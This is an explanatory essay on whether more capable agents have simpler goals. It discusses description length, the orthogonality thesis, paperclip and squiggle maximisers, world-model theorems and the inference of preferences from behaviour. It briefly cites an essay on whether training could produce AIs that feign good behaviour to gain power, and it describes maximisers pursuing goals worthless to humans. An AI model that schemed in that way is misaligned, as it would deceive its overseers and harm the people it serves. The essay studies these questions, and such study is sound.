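# Whether more competent agents have simpler objectives

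## What "competent" and "simple" mean here

An agent is anything that takes in information and acts towards some end, such as an animal, a person or a chess program. Agents differ in how well they reach their ends and in how complicated those ends are. Philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the two are related. Some expect a very capable AI system to settle on a goal so simple that it leaves out almost everything people care about. Others expect capable systems to have goals at least as complicated as human ones, and still others see no reason to expect either.

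Much of the dispute comes from differing definitions. People use "simple" for at least four properties of a goal or an agent, and a claim that holds for one often fails for another.

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) places a thermostat, a chess engine and a human being on one scale of agency. The thermostat's goal can be stated as a single number, and its ability is just as narrow. Levine points out that if someone wires its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will keep chilling a room that is already too cold. A chess engine plans many moves ahead, and its goal, checkmate, can be stated in a few pages, including the rules of chess. A human being pursues goals for decades and revises them along the way, and nobody has managed to write them all down.

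The fourth case, the squiggle maximiser, is a hypothetical AI, far more capable than any person, that fills the universe with some small pattern of no value to humans. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry on the research forum Alignment Forum, contrasts its one simple goal with the mix of things people value, such as life, love and variety. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* uses the agent's older name and states its goal in one line: the number of paperclips, times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe.

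Across the thermostat, the engine and the person, goals become more complex as competence increases. The squiggle maximiser would be an exception, but nobody has built one. The pattern is also weak evidence, because it rests on three cases and human engineers chose the goal in two of them.

### Competence and the parts of an agent

Competence is how well an agent achieves objectives across a range of situations. This follows the definition of intelligence that Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, distilled from dozens of older ones. Because range matters as much as success, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low by their standard. It can only play chess, so it ranks below a crude program that picks up simple patterns almost anywhere by keeping a table of which actions have worked.

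Researchers also use narrower measures of competence. A common one for AI systems is the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Levine reports that the horizon on a set of software tasks rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours in May 2026. The time horizon measures what a system can do but gives no information about its objectives.

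An objective, or goal, is what an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Researchers usually represent a goal formally as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome or history, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. The agent's world model describes what it should expect to observe in each state of the world and how its actions change that state. Its policy is the rule by which it picks its next action from what it has observed and done so far. In the textbook version, the world model and a candidate policy together assign a probability to every possible course of events, the utility function scores each course, and the agent adopts the policy with the highest average score.

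Keeping these parts separate prevents the common mistake of inferring a simple goal from simple behaviour, or simple behaviour from a simple goal. The paperclip maximiser's utility function fits on one line, but a policy that maximises it would have to encode a great deal of knowledge about metallurgy, logistics and strategy.

Nobody writes a utility function into a trained AI system. Engineers supply data and a training method, and many different algorithms would fit the data equally well. The method's tendency to produce some of these algorithms rather than others is called its inductive bias. If training favours simple goals over complex ones, it does so through this bias.

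### Description length

The standard way to make "simple" exact comes from algorithmic information theory, the study of how short a program can produce a given object. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) defines the description length of a string x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity or K(x), as the size in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops.

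Repeating "01" 5,000 times gives a string of 10,000 binary digits. A program that prints this string needs an instruction to print "01" repeatedly, which has a fixed length, and the number 5,000, which takes 13 binary digits to write. A program for a string twice as long would be only one digit longer.

The second string records 10,000 tosses of a fair coin. The obvious program is a print instruction followed by the whole string, which makes it slightly longer than the string. Almost certainly no program is much shorter, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of this length. Fewer than 2^m programs are shorter than m bits, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one in 1,024 strings of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string, which means that nearly every string is about as complex as it is long.

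A utility function U is a rule, so it too has a shortest program, and K(U) is the length of that program. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that no program can compute K for every string, and compression software such as gzip gives only an upper estimate. Finding a short description of a goal therefore shows that the goal is simple, but a failed search for one doesn't show that it is complex.

A more serious difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two general-purpose languages there is a constant C such that

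|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C for every string x.

The proof uses a compiler, written in the first language, that translates programs from the second. Adding this compiler to any program in the second language gives a program that works in the first. The new program is longer by the length of the compiler, which is the same whatever x is. The same argument works in the other direction.

So description length is fixed only up to a constant C that depends on the pair of languages. The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it may matter a lot for a single object, and Grünwald and Vitányi call it "not very meaningful" to say that one string has a particular complexity. Changing the language can also reverse a comparison between two goals. Each description length can change by up to C, so if goal A has a shorter description than goal B in one language, it is guaranteed to stay shorter only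 when the gap is wider than 2C.

Legg and Hutter expect C to be small for any reasonable choice of machine. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) notes that the theorem sets no upper limit on the constant, which in practice can be arbitrarily large. The philosopher Carlsmith also doubts that the constant can be ignored, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, an essay on whether training might produce AIs that feign good behaviour to gain power. For goals, the doubters have the better case, because two goals might differ in length by a few thousand bits, and a compiler between two everyday programming languages can easily be longer than that. A language with a built-in command for "human flourishing" would make that goal one of the shortest to specify.

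How simple an objective is depends on the language used to describe it. The paperclip maximiser's goal takes one line of English because the reader already knows what a paperclip is. A bare programming language has no such word, and a program that picked out paperclips from a physical description of the world would be much longer.

Conditional description length, K(U|W), deals with this directly. It is the length of the shortest program for U when the program receives W as an input that doesn't count toward the length. If W is an agent's world model, K(U|W) measures how much information the goal adds to what the agent already knows. This can be much less than K(U). The coin-toss string has a description length of about 10,000 bits, but almost zero given the string itself, because the program only has to copy its input. Conditional description length also has an invariance theorem, and *Kolmogorov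 Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) notes that the constant is the same for every object and every input. The choice of language therefore doesn't matter more when the world model is bigger.

### Four things people call simple

A goal can have a short description in a fixed language, chosen without regard to the agent. This is K(U), with its constant.

An objective can also have a short description in the agent's own concepts. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. *Wabi-sabi* probably takes more explaining. But once a mind has both concepts, it is hard to see why pursuing one should take much more machinery than pursuing the other, since the goal only has to point at an existing concept. By Carlsmith's arithmetic, pointing at any one of 2^50 concepts (about a million billion) takes no more than 50 bits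 on average, if the agent labels them efficiently.

"Simple" often means that the agent has one aim rather than many. People who call the squiggle maximiser simple usually have this partly in mind. But the number of aims depends on how one groups them. A paperclip maximiser has one aim if "more paperclips" counts as a single aim, and a vast number if each paperclip counts separately.

The last meaning is consistent behaviour, where the agent's choices fit one ranking and it does not undo today what it did yesterday. As Levine sets out a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent chooses as if it were maximising the average value of some utility function if it meets four conditions: it can compare any two gambles, it never prefers in a circle, it does not reverse its preferences abruptly when the odds shift slightly, and it does not change its mind between two gambles when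 someone mixes both with the same third one. These conditions do not limit how long the function's description is. An agent can consistently follow a random ranking of a thousand outcomes, which takes about 8,500 bits to write down.

Each of the four properties can occur without the other three. A controller that can make each of a building's 10,000 rooms warm or cold illustrates this. The controller's goal is a pattern of warm and cold rooms, which can be written as a string of 10,000 binary digits. In three of the four cases below, each room's setting counts as a separate aim.

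| The controller | Short in a fixed language | Short in its own concepts | Single aim | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at warm odd rooms and cold even rooms, but has no concept of odd or even and stores the goal as a list. Often undoes its own settings. | Yes | No | No | No |
| Aims at the random pattern it recorded on its first day, and stores the goal as "as on day one". Often undoes its own settings. | No | Yes | No | No |
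| Aims at a random pattern recorded nowhere else, and only the complete pattern has any value. Often undoes its own settings. | No | No | Yes | No |
| Aims at a random pattern recorded nowhere else, room by room. Never undoes a setting. | No | No | No | Yes |

The first row needs a qualification. K(U|W) can never be much larger than K(U), because a program can ignore its extra input. In that strict sense, any objective that is short in the fixed language is also short for the agent. An objective can be short in the fixed language but long for the agent only if the agent has to build its goals from the concepts it has, and those concepts lack something the short program uses. This is presumably true of real agents much of the time.

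### The possible answers

With the terms in place, the question has five candidate answers.

- Competence favours simple goals. Whatever makes an agent better at understanding the world also pares down what it pursues. The best-known version of this view ends with something like a squiggle maximiser.
- Competence favours complex goals. A more capable agent draws finer distinctions and so finds more things to care about, as a person does compared with a thermostat.
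- Competence only raises the ceiling. A thermostat has nowhere to put a goal about checkmate. A person can hold such a goal, and can also care about little except money. On this view simple goals turn up at every level of competence and complex ones only higher up, so the average may rise although nothing pushes any particular agent towards complexity.
- The link is an artefact of definitions. Competence and simplicity go together, or come apart, because of how someone chose to measure them.
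- There is no link. An agent's competence is no guide to how complex its goals are. The thermostat is awkward for the strictest form of this view, which is more plausible for agents that have room to spare.

The fourth answer deserves more attention because the best-known formal measure of intelligence depends on simplicity. Legg and Hutter score an agent by adding up its expected reward in every computable environment, weighting the reward in each environment μ by 2^−K(μ), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the environment's shortest description. An environment whose description is ten bits longer than another's therefore counts about a thousandth as much. Each environment includes the task as well as the setting, because it determines the rewards, so an agent scores well mainly by succeeding at tasks with short descriptions.

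Legg and Hutter defend the weighting with Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their emphasis on performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Either way, the measure is not evidence that capable agents have simple goals of their own, because it assumes that every agent pursues reward. A highly capable agent that pursued something else could score no better than an incapable one.

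The choice of definition can also create a link between competence and simplicity. Suppose an agent learns more about the world but keeps exactly the same goal. The goal's complexity in a fixed language, K(U), doesn't change, but its complexity in the agent's own concepts, K(U|W), may fall because W now contains more of what the goal refers to.

### Possible and likely

Each answer can also be read as a claim about which agents could exist or about which agents we should expect. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes it to mean that there is no intrinsic relationship between the two, so success in training a very capable system does not guarantee any particular final goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the thesis and calls the paperclip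 scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. It argues that the two are bound together in evolved creatures, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a reason to doubt that evolved minds will have arbitrary goals, but it does not rule out a capable agent, evolved or not, that has one. A single squiggle maximiser would refute the claim that capable agents must have complex goals, but not the claim that they usually do.

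Saying what is likely requires weighting the possibilities, and the choice of weighting can decide the answer before any evidence is considered. A goal picked uniformly at random from all those that can be written in 10,000 bits will almost certainly be complex, just as coin tosses almost never produce a compressible string. But if each extra bit in a goal's shortest program halves its probability, as in Legg and Hutter's weighting of environments, a goal twenty bits shorter than another is about a million times as likely. Carlsmith warns against a cruder version of this, in which "simpler" just means "more probable to begin with". Simple goals are then likely by definition, and we learn nothing about agents. The likely goals of real agents depend on how those agents are produced, through the inductive bias of training for a neural network or natural selection for an animal, and neither process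 has to match either weighting.

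## Which goals a capable system could have

According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, with each possible agent as a point. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* makes the same claim without mentioning axes.

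Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This is narrower than what some philosophers mean by rationality. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom can agree without giving up his thesis, because the man could still be an excellent planner. The thesis also doesn't depend on David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. It only requires that an agent can have some desire strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce.

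Bostrom qualifies the orthogonality thesis in three ways. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for very complex motivations. Motivations must also be connected to how an agent makes decisions before they count as its own, which takes processing power. And a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. These qualifications don't rule out a highly intelligent agent with a simple goal, but they do make the thesis weaker than the "absolute separation" of intelligence and values that *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues against.

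### Armstrong's defence

Bostrom argued for the thesis only briefly. Armstrong defends it at length in *General Purpose Intelligence*, though he concedes that it is false if "taken literally". He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals too complex to use. No agent can act sensibly on a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to check. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

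The argument starts with AIXI, a mathematical design for an ideal agent that maximises a reward signal better than any other agent, up to a constant. No computer could run it, but the design works with any reward signal. Armstrong reasons that any measurable goal can be paired with a signal that gives reward when the goal is met, so an ideal agent could pursue any such goal.

This step proves less than it seems to, because maximising a signal is not quite the same as caring about what the signal measures. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI. AIXI-tl can care only about functions of its sensory data, and its design would be hard to rework so that it cared about the amount of diamond in the world. Armstrong acknowledges that measuring goals raises problems of this kind but leaves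 them aside.

The argument can be extended to agents that could physically exist. Suppose an ideal agent with goal G tries to design a machine that fits inside our universe and pursues G as well as possible. If it succeeds, a capable physical agent with goal G is possible, even though the ideal agent is not. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore hold that, for some G, both the ideal agent and a human society with a million years to work on the problem would fail to design such a machine. They must also hold that a rich and highly motivated society could not pursue G itself, since it would then be a capable agent with that goal.

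The argument from an ideal designer adds little, because the best physical agent the designer could find for G might still pursue it poorly, and whether it would is the point in dispute. The example of the society is more persuasive. People organise themselves competently around very strange aims when someone pays or threatens them, so it is hard to name a clear, achievable goal that no capable group could pursue.

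Armstrong then argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they could give it a wide range of goals. If a design has a separate slot for a utility function, they can put in any function they like. Other designs could at least copy human goals, which range from those of saints to those of serial killers. Armstrong widens this range further by turning instrumental goals into final ones. A person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task without becoming less intelligent. A program could reproduce this arrangement, with one part that checks progress towards a goal G and another whose main goal is to avoid punishment by the first.

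Armstrong distinguishes two ways the orthogonality thesis could fail for superhuman systems. Every superintelligence that people build might end up with one of a few goals, or some large categories of goals might be unreachable. He finds the first very unlikely, because designers who wanted a particular goal would actively guard against drift away from it. He admits that this argument is weaker against the second.

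One of Armstrong's constructions combines a human-level AI that has goal G with an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. The AI asks the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then picks the action that best serves G. The combined system is superintelligent and pursues G. But the human-level AI has to recognise which outcomes serve G, so this method only yields goals simple enough for a human-level mind to apply. The construction is therefore better evidence that a highly competent system can have a simple goal than that it can have a goal beyond human understanding.

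### As tractable as the goal

Arbital's entry separates a weak form of the orthogonality thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that for any goal an agent could feasibly work towards, some possible agent pursues it. Under the strong form, such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or especially complicated, and its only difficulty is working out which actions achieve the goal.

The main argument for the strong form is a thought experiment in which aliens credibly offer people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. They would also remember to eat, and would do scientific research if it led to more paperclips later. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way without the money. It could do research without being curious, as long as it understood as well as we do that research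 would lead to more paperclips. So a simple goal doesn't handicap an agent that can work out what the goal requires.

Arbital sums up the strong form by saying that agents are as tractable as their goals. Its example of a hopeless goal is to make the SHA-512 hash of a digital record of the universe's entire quantum state equal zero as often as possible. SHA-512 is a hash function, which turns any file into a string of 512 bits, and changing one bit of the file changes the string unpredictably. No amount of money would help people achieve this goal, because nobody can tell which actions would bring it closer.

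That goal has a short description, since the code for SHA-512 takes a page or two and the rest fits in a sentence. The heating controller with a random pattern for 10,000 rooms has a goal with a far longer description relative to the controller's size, yet achieving it takes only time. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) offers description length and the computing resources needed to achieve a goal as separate measures of the goal's complexity. The thesis limits the computing resources that capable agents' goals can require much more than it limits the length of their descriptions.

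Arbital also appeals to the number of possible minds. If a mind takes a million bits to specify, the claim that some mind wants paperclips has 2^1,000,000 chances to be true. A commenter on the entry replies that no integer has two different prime factorisations, even though there are infinitely many integers. A large number of possible minds makes a strange one plausible only if no hidden rule forbids it. The entry presents the argument as a way to make readers' intuitions less rigid.

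The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a more specific objection in the comments. Perhaps an agent's goal has to shape its behaviour at every scale, down to fairly small internal computations. A complex goal would then add more overhead than a simple one. The agent could use a pointer to its goal, such as "I want whatever is written in the envelope over there", but even the pointer might be longer than the simplest goals. Christiano therefore expects that systems with complex goals may have to do slightly more work.

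This would favour simple goals, though perhaps not by much. In Christiano's toy model, the productivities of two projects vary randomly, typically by a factor of two, and a project with a 5 per cent handicap still comes out ahead about 48 per cent of the time. The handicap matters more in a long contest, where luck averages out, or in a field with many competitors. Nobody has measured how much a complex goal handicaps a system, so the objection gives a reason to doubt the strong form but doesn't show that the effect is large.

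### The ceiling on complex goals

Bostrom's remark about memory can be made exact. Suppose a fixed procedure, c bits long, can read an agent's utility function U off the agent's program. Running the procedure on the program is then one way to produce U, so

K(U) ≤ (length of the agent's program) + c.

A system's storage capacity sets an upper limit on the complexity of its goal, but no lower limit. A thermostat with a few hundred bits of control logic cannot store a goal whose shortest description is a million bits long, while an agent with a trillion bits can have a goal of a hundred bits and use the rest for knowledge and planning.

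Even this limit has an exception, Christiano's envelope, because the inequality applies only to goals stored inside the agent. A small machine could aim to arrange tiles in whatever pattern someone has printed on a sheet of paper. The pattern may be far longer than the machine's program, because the detail is on the sheet.

A shortage of memory may also lead an agent to simplify a goal it already has. Bostrom notes that an agent has a reason to delete part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of memory to store and is unlikely ever to affect a decision. This reason should weaken as memory becomes more plentiful for the agent. But a more competent agent can better predict which parts of its goal will never matter, so it could delete them more safely.

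### Harder goals and better models

No theorem establishes how complex a capable agent's own goals must be. The closest results are about what an agent must know to achieve many different goals.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that receive a goal and try to achieve it. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the odds of each action's results never change. A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several lists. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals on the longest list. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

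The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose an investigator wants to know how often pressing a certain lever opens a door. The agent meets its goal if it first turns left and the door then opens on at most 30 of the next 100 presses, or if it first turns right and the door then opens on more than 30. A competent agent chooses the likelier option, so its first turn shows which one that is. The investigator repeats the test with other numbers to find where the agent changes its first turn. If it changes at about 40, the lever opens the door about 40 per cent of the time. Similar bets work for every state and action, so the agent's choices are enough to reconstruct a model of its whole environment.

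If P is the true probability of some result and P̂ is the estimate, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an outcome with even odds, the choices of a perfect agent that can handle goals of depth 51 give an estimate of the outcome's probability that is guaranteed to be within 0.1 of the truth. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent gives the same guarantee at depth 101. For a perfect agent at depth 5,001, the estimate is within 0.01. Richens and colleagues also prove that the guarantee fails for agents that only pursue goals for the next step, because their choices may contain no information about the probabilities.

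In tests of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, the average error fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent sees only in part, and to agents that choose partly at random, if their failure rate is below one half.

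Richens and colleagues describe deeper goals as more complex, but a deep goal can have a short description. "Open the door a thousand times" has a depth of a thousand. Their theorem shows that an agent needs an accurate model of its environment to be competent across many deep goals. Where the environment is irregular, that model takes memory, and an agent without enough memory must fail at some of the goals. Every goal in the theorem comes from outside the agent, so the result doesn't cover what an agent pursues for its own sake.

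The result also gives Armstrong some support. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can use an accurate world model to find good plans for any well-defined objective. In their setting, the knowledge that makes an agent good at one wide range of goals would also be useful for others, although turning that knowledge into a plan might still take a lot of computation.

### Limited capacity and simpler targets

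Research on limited capacity comes closer to showing that weaker agents aim at simpler things. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, consider an agent that chooses repeatedly among actions with unknown rewards. Finding the best action may take more information than it can gather in a reasonable time, so the agent picks its own target, an action that may be merely good enough. It looks for the target that minimises

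(bits needed to identify the target) + β × (average squared shortfall in reward).

The shortfall is the difference between the reward for the target and the reward for the best action. The designer chooses β, and the agent strongly favors the best action when β is large but acts almost at random when β is near zero.

If a dial has 1,024 settings, each equally likely to be the best, identifying the best one takes ten bits. If the reward falls off slowly on either side of it, the agent can settle for identifying the block of 16 neighbouring settings that contains it, which takes only six bits. Arumugam and Van Roy prove that a good-enough target never needs more information than the best action. In their simulations, some values of β even led the agent to the best action sooner than Thompson sampling, a standard method that always aims to learn the best action.

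Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, define capacity as the number of bits an agent can carry from its beliefs into a decision. The smallest average shortfall an agent can achieve never increases with capacity. In one simulation, an agent chooses among three options with expected rewards of −1, 0 and 1, and is uncertain about each. When the penalty for using information is small, it tries all three from time to time. As the penalty grows, it drops the worst option and then the middle one, and picks only the best. When the penalty is very large, it chooses at random.

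The agent's reward function stays the same throughout. The action it tries to identify, or the rule by which it chooses, gets simpler, but neither is an objective in the sense used here. If the result did apply to objectives, it would suggest that added competence allows more complex goals, but only while capacity is scarce. The result gives no reason to think that an agent would use spare capacity on a complicated goal.

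### Whether goals and competence come apart

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor accepts that intelligent agents can have very different goals but denies that goals and intelligence are independent. Taylor contrasts the strong form of orthogonality with "diagonality", the view that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor argues that increasing intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values the same.

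Taylor reads the strong form as a claim about program length:

K(agent) ≈ K(its intelligence) + K(its goal) + a constant.

The sum is too large if a goal can reuse parts that the agent needs anyway. Taylor gives the example of a mind that understands the world by comparing it with certain algebraic structures. Such a mind needs little extra code for a goal about those structures, because it already has the concepts. Reuse shortens the goal's description from K(U) to K(U|W), where W is the agent's world model. Some pairings of a mind with a goal therefore have shorter programs than others, so the strong form is false on Taylor's reading. But Arbital states the strong form in terms of how hard it is to work out what achieves the goal, and the reuse of concepts doesn't refute that version.

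Taylor also argues that agents tend to change their ontology, the concepts in which they represent the world, as they learn more. A goal stated in the old concepts then needs translating, and Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for this. Paperclips are a natural category for minds at about the human level, but may be an awkward one for a mind that thinks in terms of fundamental physics. Taylor further argues that weak agents lack the resources to have fully consistent preferences, while strong agents tend towards them because others can exploit inconsistent ones. That would make more intelligent agents more consistent, but a consistent agent can have a goal of any length.

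These arguments give good reason to expect values to change with competence, but they don't settle whether the new values will be simpler. A goal that reuses an agent's existing concepts is short when described in those concepts, but it might still be very long in a fixed language. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about three degrees from fully diagonal, but says it is unclear what that number would measure. Wei Dai, replying to the post, argues that the practical problem of aligning AI is much the same as before, so long as superintelligences can end up with different values.

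Some goals also make their holder less effective, whatever concepts it uses. An agent might halve the value of a reward for each day it has to wait. It would then value a reward thirty days away at about a billionth of the same reward today, so it would have almost no reason to study, save or build tools. An agent that wants to die as soon as possible has even less reason to do these things. Armstrong's restrictions don't exclude either goal, since neither goal refers to intelligence.

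Whether these agents count as incompetent depends on the measure. If competence means gathering the knowledge and resources that help with almost any aim, both score badly because of their goals. If it means the ability to plan, an impatient agent could be excellent at it while only planning for the next day, although it would be unlikely to become that good by its own efforts. Neither problem comes from the length of the goal, since a patient version of the impatient agent could have the same program with one number changed.

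### Independent in principle

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", and finds the same ambiguity in Armstrong's paper. Even if competent agents could have goals of any feasible complexity, most of them might still have simple goals, or most might have complex ones.

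*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that many strange minds are possible but objects to treating them as the default. It argues that the paperclip maximiser correctly illustrates that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values, but that the example also depends on an unstated assumption that a "dumb" goal would survive open-ended reflection. The objection is fair, since Armstrong's existence argument doesn't show what an agent would do after long reflection on its goals. *Orthogonality is expensive* argues that a system able to serve every possible goal equally well is much less efficient as a result, so real designs may give up some of that generality to do better at particular tasks.

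Bostrom writes that it would be easier to create an AI that only counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay than one with human-like values. This doesn't follow from the orthogonality thesis, and he notes in a footnote that the thesis does not make it practically easy to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal. Sand-counting is plausibly easier if programmers write the goal by hand, because a short goal takes less writing. This is much less obvious for a system that learns from human data. Nobody writes its goal, and counting sand may be further from anything it has learned than some complicated human concern is. Sand-counting is also not obviously easier for a digital copy of a human brain, Bostrom's own example, because the copy could start with the original's complex motives and keep some of them after becoming superintelligent.

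## Reading goals and competence off behaviour

A capable agent could have a goal of almost any length, so only evidence about particular agents can show which goals such agents tend to have. Often the only evidence is what an agent does. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because any behaviour maximises some utility function.

Any agent that doesn't choose at random perfectly maximises some utility function. One such function, U, assigns 1 to every history in which the agent does what it actually does in each situation, and 0 to all other histories. The agent's own policy always scores 1, and no policy can average more. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* applies this to a creature that just twitches on the ground. Similarly, *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) notes that a rock could have the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing all observers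 that it is a rock.

This trivial utility function contains the agent's whole policy, so its description is long when the behaviour is complicated. Another utility function assigns 0 to everything, which makes every policy equally good, and it takes only a few bits to describe. A chess champion maximises both, so the complexity of the goal its behaviour maximises is undefined until someone rules out some of the candidates.

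The researcher Rohin Shah used the trivial utility function to dispute the argument that advanced AI will pursue goals because competent agents develop consistent preferences. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, his reply is that an agent could always have a utility function that ranks its actual history above all others, so consistency alone rules out no behaviour. The argument needs a further premise, such as that the agent cares only about outcomes. An agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a cherry and the cherry for an apple has wasted its money if it cares only about what it ends up with, but not if it likes swapping.

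### One policy, many goals

Real agents also make mistakes, so even more goals could explain their behaviour. Someone who smokes may want to smoke, or may be trying to stop and failing. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits a policy into a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and errors. A planner and a reward function fit an agent if together they produce its actual policy.

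Suppose a person smokes on evenings when they are stressed and abstains on evenings when they are calm. At least five combinations of goals and competence could explain this behaviour.

| How the person chooses | Reward when stressed (smoke, abstain) | Reward when calm (smoke, abstain) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the higher reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Takes the action with the lower reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 |
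| Ignores rewards, smokes if stressed and abstains if calm | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Takes the higher reward when calm and the lower when stressed | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Takes the lower reward when calm and the higher when stressed | 0, −1 | 0, −1 |

In the first row, the person likes smoking under stress and dislikes it otherwise. In the second, they want the reverse and always act against what they want. In the third, they want nothing. In the fourth, they want to abstain every evening but give in under stress, and in the fifth, they want to smoke every evening but only manage it under stress. All five predict the same behaviour every evening, so watching the person for longer cannot show which is right. Any reward function can fit the behaviour, because the planner might ignore it.

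Most people would pick the first or fourth row. Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, the preference for the shortest explanation, cannot be relied on to pick the same rows, even when the observer already knows the whole policy and environment.

Their argument has two steps. First, applying a planner to its reward function recovers the policy and takes only a short extra program, so no split can be much shorter than the policy itself. Second, the splits in the first three rows can be built from any policy with a few more lines of code. One combines a planner that picks the highest-reward action with a reward function that gives 1 for following the policy. Another flips both signs, so the planner picks the lowest-reward action and following the policy gives −1. The third combines a planner that always follows the policy with an empty reward function. These degenerate splits are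 therefore always within a small constant of the minimum length, whatever the agent is like. The proof assumes a language in which the few extra lines are short, because a rigged language could give some favoured split a one-symbol name.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable split is longer than the degenerate ones, because its planner would have to contain a full account of human error. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational, and nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

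These reasons show that the reasonable split is complicated, but so is human behaviour. If human brains work by something like wanting and planning, the reasonable split could still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. The argument also seems to prove too much. A physicist could put the entire history of the universe into its initial conditions and add laws that do nothing, but few people think this degenerate theory discredits Occam's razor in physics.

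Their result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture. Given any split, reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner respond to rewards in reverse yields the same policy and adds a few bits to the description. The fifth row comes from the fourth in this way. We therefore can't use description length to tell whether someone wants to stop smoking or wants to smoke. A machine that tries to help could do serious harm by mistaking one for the other. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, for any policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

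They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, because people often agree on both. They also conclude that these assumptions cannot come from observation alone. The follow-up essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* adds that we ascribe preferences to people to satisfy those preferences, which is a different purpose from predicting what people will do.

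The degenerate splits are a serious problem for the link between competence and simple goals, because an observer who relies on them learns nothing about the agents. An observer who always chose the empty reward function would conclude that every agent, however competent, has the simplest possible goal, while one who always chose the reward for obeying the policy would conclude that each agent's goal is as complex as its behaviour.

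Looking inside an agent can help distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a strong hand. She may want his money, and expect to win because few hands could beat hers. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confident play that he holds one of those few hands. The two rewards are exact opposites here, but either could explain her call. If her decision procedure uses her cards and ignores how Bob has been playing, she is after the money. The observer can only infer this by knowing what the variables in the procedure stand for.

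### What description length leaves out

Even for agents that never make mistakes, description length is a poor guide to competence. Suppose an agent has a utility function U and a prior ζ, which is a probability for each way the environment might respond to its actions. Suppose also that there are finitely many actions, observations and steps. A program can then list every policy, use ζ to work out each one's average utility, and print the first policy that scores highest. It consists of a program for U, a program for ζ and a search procedure whose length c is the same for all goals. If π\* is the policy it prints, then

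K(π\*) ≤ K(U) + K(ζ) + c.

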